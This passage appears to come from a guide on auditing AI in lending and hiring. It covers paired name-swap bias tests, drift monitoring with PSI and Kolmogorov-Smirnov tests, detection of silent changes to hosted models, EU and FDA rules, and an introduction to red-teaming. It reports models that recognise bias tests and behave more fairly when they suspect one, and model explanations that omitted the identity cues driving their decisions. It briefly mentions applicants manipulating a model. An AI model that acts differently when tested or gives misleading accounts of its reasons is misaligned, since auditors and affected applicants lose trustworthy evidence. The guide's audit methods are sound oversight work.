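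If the two versions differ in more than identity, the result is hard to interpret. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and the estimates for the male versions averaged 1% to 3% higher. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions contained words such as "empathetic". The researchers repeated the test on 300 résumés, changing only the name, title and pronouns. The male versions then received higher estimates from three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, and from one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where the researchers detected this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap.

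### Separating bias from random variation

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, even when its "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, is zero. The auditor should therefore send each version several times and average the answers. It also helps to test a change that should not matter. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, includes a test that replaces one Black woman's name with another's. If that changes 4% of decisions, a 4% change after swapping a man's name for a woman's is not evidence of bias.

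*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that, for 11 models, changing demographic details altered an average of 2.2% of decisions, which was within the 5% noise baseline.

The spread of scores across groups has to be compared with noise measured over the same number of scores. Morla and colleagues admit that in an early draft they compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4 and read it as substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is usually larger than the difference between two. For normally distributed scores, the expected ratio is 2.25 even without bias.

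### Counting the pairs

Suppose the lender plans to have a language model read applicants' written explanations of missed payments and recommend approval or refusal. An auditor takes 1,000 applications and makes two versions of each, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B.

| | B version approved | B version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **A version approved** | 580 | 50 |
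| **A version refused** | 30 | 340 |

The model approved 63% of the A versions and 61% of the B versions. The 920 pairs with the same answer reveal nothing about the direction of any bias. The evidence is in the 80 discordant pairs, in which the two versions received different answers. If the names had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the two counts, *b* = 50 and *c* = 30:

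χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 19² / 80 ≈ 4.5

The cut-off at the 5% level is 3.84, so the difference is statistically significant. The ordinary *z* test for two separate groups would give only 0.9, because it ignores the pairing and treats differences between applicants as noise. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.61/0.63 = 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, so a paired test can detect bias that the rule does not flag.

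Gao and colleagues ran this test on 14 models. Each model decided whether to advance fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs, with 24,024 pairs of Black and White names. These are five of the results:

| Model and release date | Only White version advanced | Only Black version advanced | Discordant pairs | Gap in percentage points (plus favours White names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
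| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in almost 12% of pairs, but about equally in each direction, so its gap is not significant. Gemma changed its answer in only 2% of pairs, and nearly two-thirds of those changes favoured the Black name. An auditor who reported only how often a name changed the decision would wrongly conclude that GPT-oss was the more biased model. Its inconsistency is still a problem for applicants.

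McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Each job in this experiment supplied four pairs, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole jobs. This did not change their main conclusions.

### Which groups the models favour

Early results conflicted. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a 2024 study of three language models and nine occupations, in which the models favoured White names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. In another 2024 paper, Gaebler and colleagues found that most of the eight models they tested rated women and members of racial minorities slightly higher. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reports that, in an experiment using real mortgage applications, the models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates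 for Black applicants.

The age of the model explains some of the disagreement. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them but not significantly after correction for multiple tests, and four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women.

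But the models' age cannot be the whole explanation, because Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities. They asked for ratings of teachers, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for yes-or-no decisions on other entry-level jobs.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran the broadest experiment, with 29 models and 177 occupations. They stated each candidate's sex, race and disability, had the model choose between two candidates with different qualifications, and used regression to separate the effect of identity from that of qualifications. After post-training, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to human preferences, models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often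 than non-disabled ones.

Wang and colleagues compared ten of these models with their versions before post-training and found that post-training had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and made the disability penalty two and a half times as large. The penalty was still far smaller than among human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in earlier experiments. An audit limited to race and sex, like most of those published under New York's law, would miss the disability penalty.

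Other studies still find a preference for men, as in the salary estimates collected by Keita and colleagues. *Open source AI hiring bots favor men* (Claburn, 2025), an article in The Register, describes research in which freely available models recommended men more often, particularly for well-paid jobs. The favoured group varies between studies, so the lender's auditor has to test the lender's model on the lender's task.

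### Realistic prompts

The text surrounding a task can matter as much as the task itself. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and told them in every test not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the instruction worked, and the four open models had gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points.

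Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

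The largest gaps, of up to 12 points, all favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps remained about the same after the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, although those phrases had seemed a likely cause.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex. An auditor who read one explanation at a time would have seen only ordinary-sounding reasons, so reading explanations cannot replace paired tests.

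Context can also disadvantage women and minorities. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements for six models. Assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered female candidates' scores, and implicitly exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores.

An auditor should therefore use the deployer's exact prompt, including any instruction about how selective to be. Even Karvonen and Marks's experiments omitted the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally provide.

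### Models that recognise the test

Two applications that differ only in the names look like a test, and a model may answer more carefully when it detects one. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 between people asking for charitable aid. When the appeals differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial disparity was $36. When the appeals also told different stories, which disguised the test, the disparity was $121. The models favoured minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but put some minority groups lower when they ranked appeals side by side.

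Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage, and did not find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

To learn how small a bias they could detect, they planted known disparities in the data. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Their results therefore make a large bias unlikely under the conditions they tested, but a small one could have gone undetected. They also used minimal prompts, so the effect that Karvonen and Marks found could still occur in these models.

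Ranking applications that were identical except for one detail did not show whether the models were biased. The models gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in race, but also to every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the request had been for, the models said it was a bias test 89% of the time for both kinds of set. A tie may mean that the model is fair, that it recognised the test, or that the applications were nearly identical.

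To disguise a bias test, auditors can mix strong and weak applications, give each group the same share of each, and estimate the gap between groups over the whole set. With sets disguised this way, only 2% of the models' answers to the open question mentioned a bias test.

Each group also needs to appear equally often in each position in the list. The models ranked the first candidate 0.11 places higher on average, an effect about as large as any demographic difference in the study. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) tested 22 models on pairs of CVs, showing each pair twice and swapping the male and female names the second time, so that a difference in CV quality could not be mistaken for a preference for one sex.

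### Comparison with results from real use

A paired test shows whether a person would have received a different result with a different identity, while outcome statistics, such as the impact ratio, show whether groups received different results. The findings can differ because real applicants differ in much more than their names.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had nine language models score about 10,000 real combinations of candidate and job after removing the candidates' names. Each model's lowest impact ratio by race fell between 0.64 and 0.81, and eight of the nine models failed the four-fifths rule. Swapping names would not have revealed these disparities, because the models never received a name.

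GPT-4o, for example, selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates and 66% of Black candidates. The models' ratios do not prove that they were biased, because the candidates' qualifications may also have differed between groups. The researchers also work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared the language models with the company's own product, which had a ratio of 0.96.

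Models can still respond to a person's identity after names are removed. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could accurately infer race and sex from redacted applications, and that redaction barely changed the impact ratios. Karvonen and Marks found that listing a historically Black college instead of a mostly White one was enough to change decisions.

Dialect can also hint at a person's identity, and swapping names doesn't change it. Lukk describes a 2024 study in which models expressed positive views of African Americans when asked directly, but associated highly negative traits with speakers of African American English. In the lender's case, the auditor could write the same explanation of a missed payment in two dialects and compare the recommendations. Age also needs a separate test because a name is a poor guide to it. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed claims to proceed that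 Workday's screening software discriminated against older workers, as well as women and Black applicants.

A paired test of the model also does not cover the recruiter or loan officer who makes the final decision. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose candidates of different races at equal rates on their own, but followed a biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. To test the whole process, the auditor would also have to show the reviewers the paired applications.

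It is best to run both kinds of test on the same applications. For the real teaching applicants, Gaebler and colleagues found that the direction of GPT-3.5's impact ratios by race depended on the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to receive the top score of 5, but White applicants were more likely to receive at least a 4. These estimates were imprecise and could not show whether the model was biased or the applicants differed. The paired test showed that the model scored the same applications higher when they carried names from minority groups.

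If the lender's model passes a paired test but has an impact ratio of 0.75, the auditor should look at differences between the applicants' files, clues to identity that the test did not vary, and what the loan officers did. A model that favours group B's names could also have an impact ratio of 1, if group B's applications are weaker on average and the two groups are therefore approved at the same rate. Treating identical applications differently because of the applicants' names is closer to the disparate treatment that US federal agencies still pursue than a low impact ratio is.

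## Detecting drift after deployment

The lender also says in its policy that it monitors the model monthly. An accuracy score or a bias test describes a model on the day of the test, but the lender may use the model for years. Drift is a change after deployment in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy, measured against a baseline. It can happen because applicants or the economy change while the model stays the same. A supplier can also change the model, sometimes without telling its customers.

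### Changes in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Suppose the lender sorts applicants into four bands by score, with a quarter of them in each band at baseline. To keep the example simple, suppose also that it lends to everyone and so learns who repays. Each cell gives a band's share of applicants and the proportion of that band who repay.

| Score band | Baseline | Inputs change | Relation changes |
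|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25%, of whom 55% repay | 40%, of whom 55% repay | 25%, of whom 42% repay |
| Second | 25%, of whom 80% repay | 30%, of whom 80% repay | 25%, of whom 70% repay |
| Third | 25%, of whom 90% repay | 20%, of whom 90% repay | 25%, of whom 82% repay |
| Highest | 25%, of whom 95% repay | 10%, of whom 95% repay | 25%, of whom 90% repay |
| Everyone | 80% repay | 73.5% repay | 71% repay |

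Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. For example, a lender that starts advertising on a price-comparison website might attract more applicants with low credit scores, but a given score would still imply the same chance of repayment. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In a recession, applicants might have the same scores as before, but fewer people in every score band would repay.

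The outcome rate is the share of all applicants who repay. If band *i* has a share *a* of the applicants and a repayment rate *r*, then

outcome rate = *a*₁*r*₁ + *a*₂*r*₂ + *a*₃*r*₃ + *a*₄*r*₄

The outcome rate can therefore fall for either reason, and the lender cannot tell which from the fall alone. If only the inputs changed, the scores are still correct and the lender should expect to refuse more people. If the relation changed, the scores are too optimistic and the lender has to recalibrate or retrain the model.

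The two changes can also cancel out. A recession could lower repayment to the figures in the last column just as the lender began to attract safer applicants, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of them in the four bands. In that case 78.8% would repay, so the outcome rate would barely move even though every score overstated the chance of repayment.

An input to a credit model can change even when the applicants have not. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new company checks everyone's credit for marketing, every applicant gains an enquiry and looks riskier. A statistical test cannot distinguish this from a real change in who is applying, so somebody has to investigate.

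Drift can also be sudden. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that warned hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, when patients' symptoms changed, its alerts rose by 43%, and staff temporarily switched it off.

### The population stability index

Lenders usually look for changes in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). For each band, *q* is the baseline share and *p* is the current share:

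PSI = sum over all bands of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

The change in inputs in the example gives an index of about 0.23.

| Score band | *q* | *p* | (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 × ln 0.4 = 0.137 |
| Total | | | 0.228 |

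By the usual rule, an index value below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the lender has to rebuild the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index's name and these cut-offs to a 1994 text by Lewis. Lewis did not derive the cut-offs from any stated size of change or risk of error.

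The cut-offs are the same for every sample size. Even if nothing has changed, random variation produces an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1)/(number of applicants). With ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 0.18, which is in the range that calls for investigation. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each combination below and counted how often the index reached 0.25. The moderate change has a true index of 0.1.

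| Applicants | No change, 5 bands | No change, 10 bands | Moderate change, 5 bands | Moderate change, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 applicants and ten bands, a lender would decide to rebuild a good model almost a quarter of the time. Potgieter and colleagues are less convincing when they also count the low figures for 500 applicants as a failure because the index rarely triggers a rebuild despite a moderate change. A larger sample estimates the true value of 0.1 more accurately, so the index should seldom reach 0.25. Not rebuilding is a mistake only if the lender considers the moderate change serious enough to justify a rebuild.

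Nobody can tell from the number 0.1 how serious the change is. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the lender first state the largest change it would tolerate in any band's share, such as five percentage points, and then test whether the actual change exceeds it. The lender can also convert this tolerance into a limit on losses. If the default rates in the four bands are 45%, 20%, 10% and 5%, a change of at most five points in each band's share can alter the overall default rate by at most 0.05 × (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05), or four percentage points.

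The index has two other weaknesses. It ignores direction when the baseline bands are equal, so it would still be 0.23 if the shares had shifted towards safer applicants and become 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. It also can't be calculated when a band is empty, because the formula then takes the logarithm of zero. Some versions, including the one that Potgieter and colleagues use, leave out empty bands. If the four shares became 35%, 35%, 30% and 0%, that version would give an index of about 0.08, which needs no action under the usual rule even though a band that held a quarter of the baseline population is now empty. The auditor should find out how the lender's software handles empty bands.

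### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up the shares from the lowest band upwards and finds the largest gap between the baseline and current totals. Here the largest gap is at the lowest two bands, which held 50% of applicants at baseline and 70% after the change in inputs, so the statistic is 0.20. The test is usually run on individual scores, which avoids arbitrary bands.

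The test is too sensitive for the large samples that banks have. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare a baseline of 50% men and 50% women with a later sample of 100,000 people, 50.5% of them men. The test gives a *p*-value of 0.15%, so the lender would have to reject the hypothesis of no change, although a shift of half a percentage point is very unlikely to affect the model. The test also needs categories with a natural order, such as income levels, so it cannot be used to compare whether people applied in a branch, online or by phone.

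Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest using the overlap between the two distributions, which is easier to explain to a board. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share, baseline or current, in each band. In the example that is 25% + 25% + 20% + 10%, or 80%, meaning that a fifth of the applicants have moved to a different band. Like the index, the overlap does not measure whether the model's predictions are still right.

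### Accuracy, calibration and late results

To check whether the predictions are still accurate, the lender has to compare them with what borrowers did. If the model predicted an average default risk of 5% for 2,000 new borrowers, about 100 should default. If the model is accurate, the number would usually fall between 81 and 119, so 140 defaults would be strong evidence that it now underestimates risk. With only 100 borrowers, the expected number is five, and even nine defaults would be consistent with an accurate model.

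This comparison tests overall calibration. The lender should also make the comparison within each band, since too many defaults in one band can offset too few in another. Accuracy is less informative because it depends on the cut-off and on how many people default.

Both measures arrive late. Banks commonly define default as three missed payments in 12 months, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, so a lender cannot fully judge a loan until a year after making it. If a recession began in March 2026, the lender in the example would not have complete results for that month's borrowers until March 2027, and would have refused another 6,000 applications by then. An accuracy figure in this month's report describes decisions from last year, so the auditor should check which loans it covers. Missed first payments give an earlier but less reliable warning.

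Input tests exist largely because of this delay. They need only this month's applications, so the lender can run them immediately, but they cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

In practice, the lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Suppose it refuses everyone in the lowest band, and a large new employer in the area raises the share of that band who would repay from 55% to 85%. The lender's records would not change, so the model would appear as accurate as before, even though the lender was turning away more people who would have repaid.

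Monitoring can therefore reveal wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, which are the errors that matter most to applicants. Reviewers sometimes approve applicants against the model's recommendation, and those loans provide some evidence about wrong refusals. But the reviewers presumably chose applicants who looked better than their scores, so the results do not apply to the rest of the band.

The most reliable remedy is to lend small amounts to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. A lender that did this for 2% of its 6,000 refusals would make 120 loans. At a repayment rate of 55%, about 54 borrowers would default, and the lender would know the band's repayment rate to within nine percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise to 85%, but not to 60%. If the lender considers this too expensive, its reports should at least state that the accuracy figures cover only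 approved borrowers.

If hospital staff give extra care to the patients a model flags, they will prevent some of the predicted complications, and the model will look inaccurate even if it is useful.

### When the measures disagree

In the lender's example, input tests would raise a false alarm after the change in inputs and miss the model's errors after the change in the relation. After the change in inputs, the index is 0.23, high enough to call for an investigation, but the model correctly predicts that 73.5% of the new applicants will repay. After the change in the relation, the index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic are both zero, but the model predicts that 80% will repay and only 71% do.

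Du Pisanie and colleagues built a similar disagreement into simulated data on 10,000 customers, each described by ten characteristics. They changed the distributions of two characteristics so that one raised the predicted risk of default and the other lowered it by about as much. The average predicted risk hardly moved, so an analyst who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that the customers had not changed. They also warn that a model for collecting overdue debts can pass every input test while inflation makes customers less able to pay.

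Updating a model can restore some measures of its performance but not others. Davis and colleagues recalibrated a model that predicts which surgical patients will return to hospital, and restored its overall accuracy and calibration. But its sensitivity, the share of returning patients it flagged, fell below the original level. The hospital would have to decide which of these measures it cares about before judging whether the update succeeded.

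### Gaps between groups

Overall figures can also hide a decline in one group. Suppose 90% of the lender's borrowers belong to group A and 10% to group B, and the model is right about 90% of each. If its accuracy rises to 91% for group A and falls to 81% for group B, the overall figure is 0.9 × 91% + 0.1 × 81% = 90%, the same as before. Researchers call a change like this fairness drift.

Davis and colleagues looked for fairness drift in 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then measured each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by race and by sex. They left one copy of each model unchanged. A monitoring program recalibrated the other copy whenever its calibration across all patients got worse. This happened twice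 for the death model, six times for the readmission model and four times for the pneumonia model.

Overall accuracy fell in all three unchanged copies, so none is an example of a gap changing while overall accuracy held steady. The difference in accuracy between women and men also widened in all three. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients.

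Recalibration restored the readmission model's overall accuracy and calibration, and returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to about its original size. But it improved calibration more for men than for women. In later years, the calibration gap tended to be wider than in the copy without updates, although this trend was not statistically significant. In the pneumonia model, recalibration kept overall calibration steady but did not close the accuracy gap between Black and White patients.

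Men made up 91% of the cases, so an update that fits the whole population mostly fits men. The gap between men and women can also shrink without the model improving for either group. In the unchanged pneumonia model, calibration became more equal because it got worse for men and stayed the same for women.

The study was exploratory, did not correct for its many comparisons, and used models the researchers built themselves, following the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator. The study still gives the lender good reason to report accuracy, calibration and impact ratios separately for each group, and again after every update. For small groups, the lender will have to combine several months of data. It also needs to decide in advance how wide a gap would make it stop using the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raised this question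 for clinical AI in 2022 but did not settle it.

### Hosted language models

The lender controls the copy of the credit-scoring model on its own computers. But the language model it plans to use to read applicants' explanations of missed payments would run on a provider's computers, and the provider could change it at any time. The provider might also change the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request), the filters that block some answers, or the tools the model can use, such as web search. Changing the hardware can also alter the output.

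Some of these changes have caused visible failures. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

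Many providers let customers request a pinned version of a model, using a name that is supposed to always refer to the same model. An unpinned name, or alias, refers to whichever version the provider currently prefers. Pinning is a sensible precaution, and the auditor should check which name the lender's software sends. But as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, customers have no practical way to confirm that the provider has left a pinned model unchanged. Pinning also doesn't prevent changes to the lender's own prompt, or to any filters and tools around the model.

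### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheap test that uses log probabilities. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every possible token a probability. Some providers reveal the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records these logarithms. They vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests. The test therefore repeats the request several times and averages the results for each token.

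To compare this month with last month, the method takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token and averages these differences over all tokens. A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the result. The test mixes the two months' replies, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If only three of 1,000 random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

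In experiments with small models, this method could often detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues ran it for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by one provider, and found 37 likely changes. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

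*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's ordinary answers. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two, and a tiny change to the model is enough to make it produce one of them consistently. The researchers find such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to each as a baseline and later check whether the mix of answers has changed.

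They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Only one matched an announcement in a provider's public list of changes. Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The old name included a version number, so a customer could have believed it was pinned to that version. Most of the endpoints were cheap, and the most expensive models may change more or less often.

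These tests are good at detecting change, but not at showing what changed or whether it matters to the lender's applicants. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 a year on a model that never changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a method that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often the auditor runs the test. The method measures a behaviour the user cares about and ignores changes smaller than a stated tolerance.

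### Fixed test sets and the need for repeats

To find out whether a change matters, the lender can keep a fixed test set, such as 1,000 old explanations with the recommendations that experienced staff agreed on. Each month it sends them to the model with the exact live prompt and compares the answers with the baseline. Because the explanations stay the same, any lasting difference must come from the system. This also means the set cannot show whether the applicants have changed, so the lender needs input tests too. It should keep the set private so that nobody can adjust the system to do well on those cases.

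The lender first has to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI in public services, measured this by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics five times with the same settings. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and 5.4% of the questions changed topic at least once across the five runs. At a similar rate, about 30 of the lender's 1,000 recommendations would differ from one month to the next. If 60 differ, something has almost certainly changed.

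Accuracy alone can miss such changes. Yorke also tried eight versions of the prompt and settings, and each matched human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. Yet different versions assigned different topics to 24% of the questions. For the lender, two versions with the same accuracy could refuse different people.

The study also shows why version names matter. Yorke compared the eight versions in April 2026 but ran the five repeats in September, using an unpinned name. The alternative versions differed from the main one on 5.0% to 11.6% of the questions, and the repeats were meant to measure how much of that was random variation.

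Yorke could not separate the effect of the settings from changes over time because the provider may have changed the model between April and September. Using a dated version name and doing all the runs on the same day would have reduced that uncertainty. Yorke also lost the raw April outputs when the cloud environment that stored them was deleted. An auditor should ask the lender to keep the full outputs of every test, not only the scores.

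### What the auditor inspects

For the lender's claim of monthly monitoring, the auditor needs the twelve reports and the records behind them.

| Evidence | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Its date, source and model version, and whether anyone replaced it during the year |
| Thresholds | A dated document that set them before the results came in |
| Alerts | Whether recalculating the measures from the raw applications produces the same alerts |
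| Response | Who opened each alert, when, what they decided and why |
| Changes and retests | A list of every change to the model, prompt, filters, tools or cut-off, with accuracy and bias tests dated after each one |

Comparing each month only with the one before can hide gradual drift. Suppose the four bands moved from 25% each to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in twelve equal monthly steps. The month-to-month index would never rise above about 0.002, and the lender's reports would show no problem, but the index measured against the original baseline would reach 0.23. A lender may have good reasons to update its baseline, such as retraining the model, but it should record those reasons and keep the old baseline for comparison.

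Thresholds can change too. If the lender investigated any index above 0.1 until June and then raised the threshold to 0.25, an index of 0.23 in July would not trigger an alert. The auditor should ask who approved the new threshold and whether they had already seen July's figures.

The time between an alert and a decision helps show how many people the delay affected. If an alert appeared on 3 March and a manager closed it on 30 June, the lender refused about 2,000 people in between with a model it had reason to doubt. "No action" can be a reasonable decision if someone recorded the reason.

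If the monitoring software sent no alerts all year, the auditor can test whether it works. One way is to take January's applications and remove some of the high-scoring ones until the four score bands, from lowest to highest, hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining applications. The auditor then runs the file through a copy of the software. If no alert appears, or if it goes to someone who has left the company, the year without alerts is not evidence of stability. The lender might also track how often reviewers override the model, although a falling rate has several possible explanations.

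Monthly reports are too infrequent for some changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a hosted model's behaviour and configuration, and a new review after any major release or serious incident. They also propose that an audit finding lapse automatically once one of its key assumptions no longer holds. Under that rule, a new model version would invalidate the lender's bias result from last spring until someone repeated the test.

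### Monitoring duties in the EU

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the system's risks. The developer must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers, and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring must follow a written plan, which an auditor can check it against. For credit scoring, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027.

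Deployers must also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, tell the developer about relevant problems, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting the monitoring duty, so its auditor would have to look in those rules for the detailed criteria.

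As Yorke notes, the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and to make sure that the systems perform consistently, but it leaves the choice of measures largely to the developers. It does not set a maximum index or a minimum accuracy. A developer could choose a lenient threshold and meet it, so the auditor should examine the reasons for the choice as well as the results.

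### The US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI medical devices in the United States, but its main guidance on monitoring them after sale is unfinished. In January 2025, it published a draft on managing AI devices throughout their life. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An auditor can use the draft as a source of good practice but not as a binding criterion.

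The rules for planned changes are more developed. A developer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the developer will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the developer of an approved device can then make changes consistent with the plan without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's August 2025 final guidance on what to put in these plans is not binding. But the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that a company has to carry out the updates exactly as planned, so an auditor can compare each update with the authorised plan.

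Generative AI is at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked, among other things, how to monitor medical devices that use it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

The FDA is also looking for better evidence from hospitals. On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is still seeking hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

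## What red-team results can show

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers look for unusual inputs that break the system, while bias tests and drift monitoring mostly measure how it treats the cases it normally receives. The lender's policy does not promise any red-teaming. But the lender plans to use a language model to read letters from strangers, some of whom may try to manipulate it, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether anyone has tested for this.

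### What the record should contain

Suppose the lender hires testers to find out whether an applicant could get the model to reveal another applicant's personal data. If the testers report only that they found "no significant issues", the auditor has nothing to check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a claim about robustness has to name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the pass mark and the test conditions. Evidence about one kind of attack or disturbance does not apply to every other kind.

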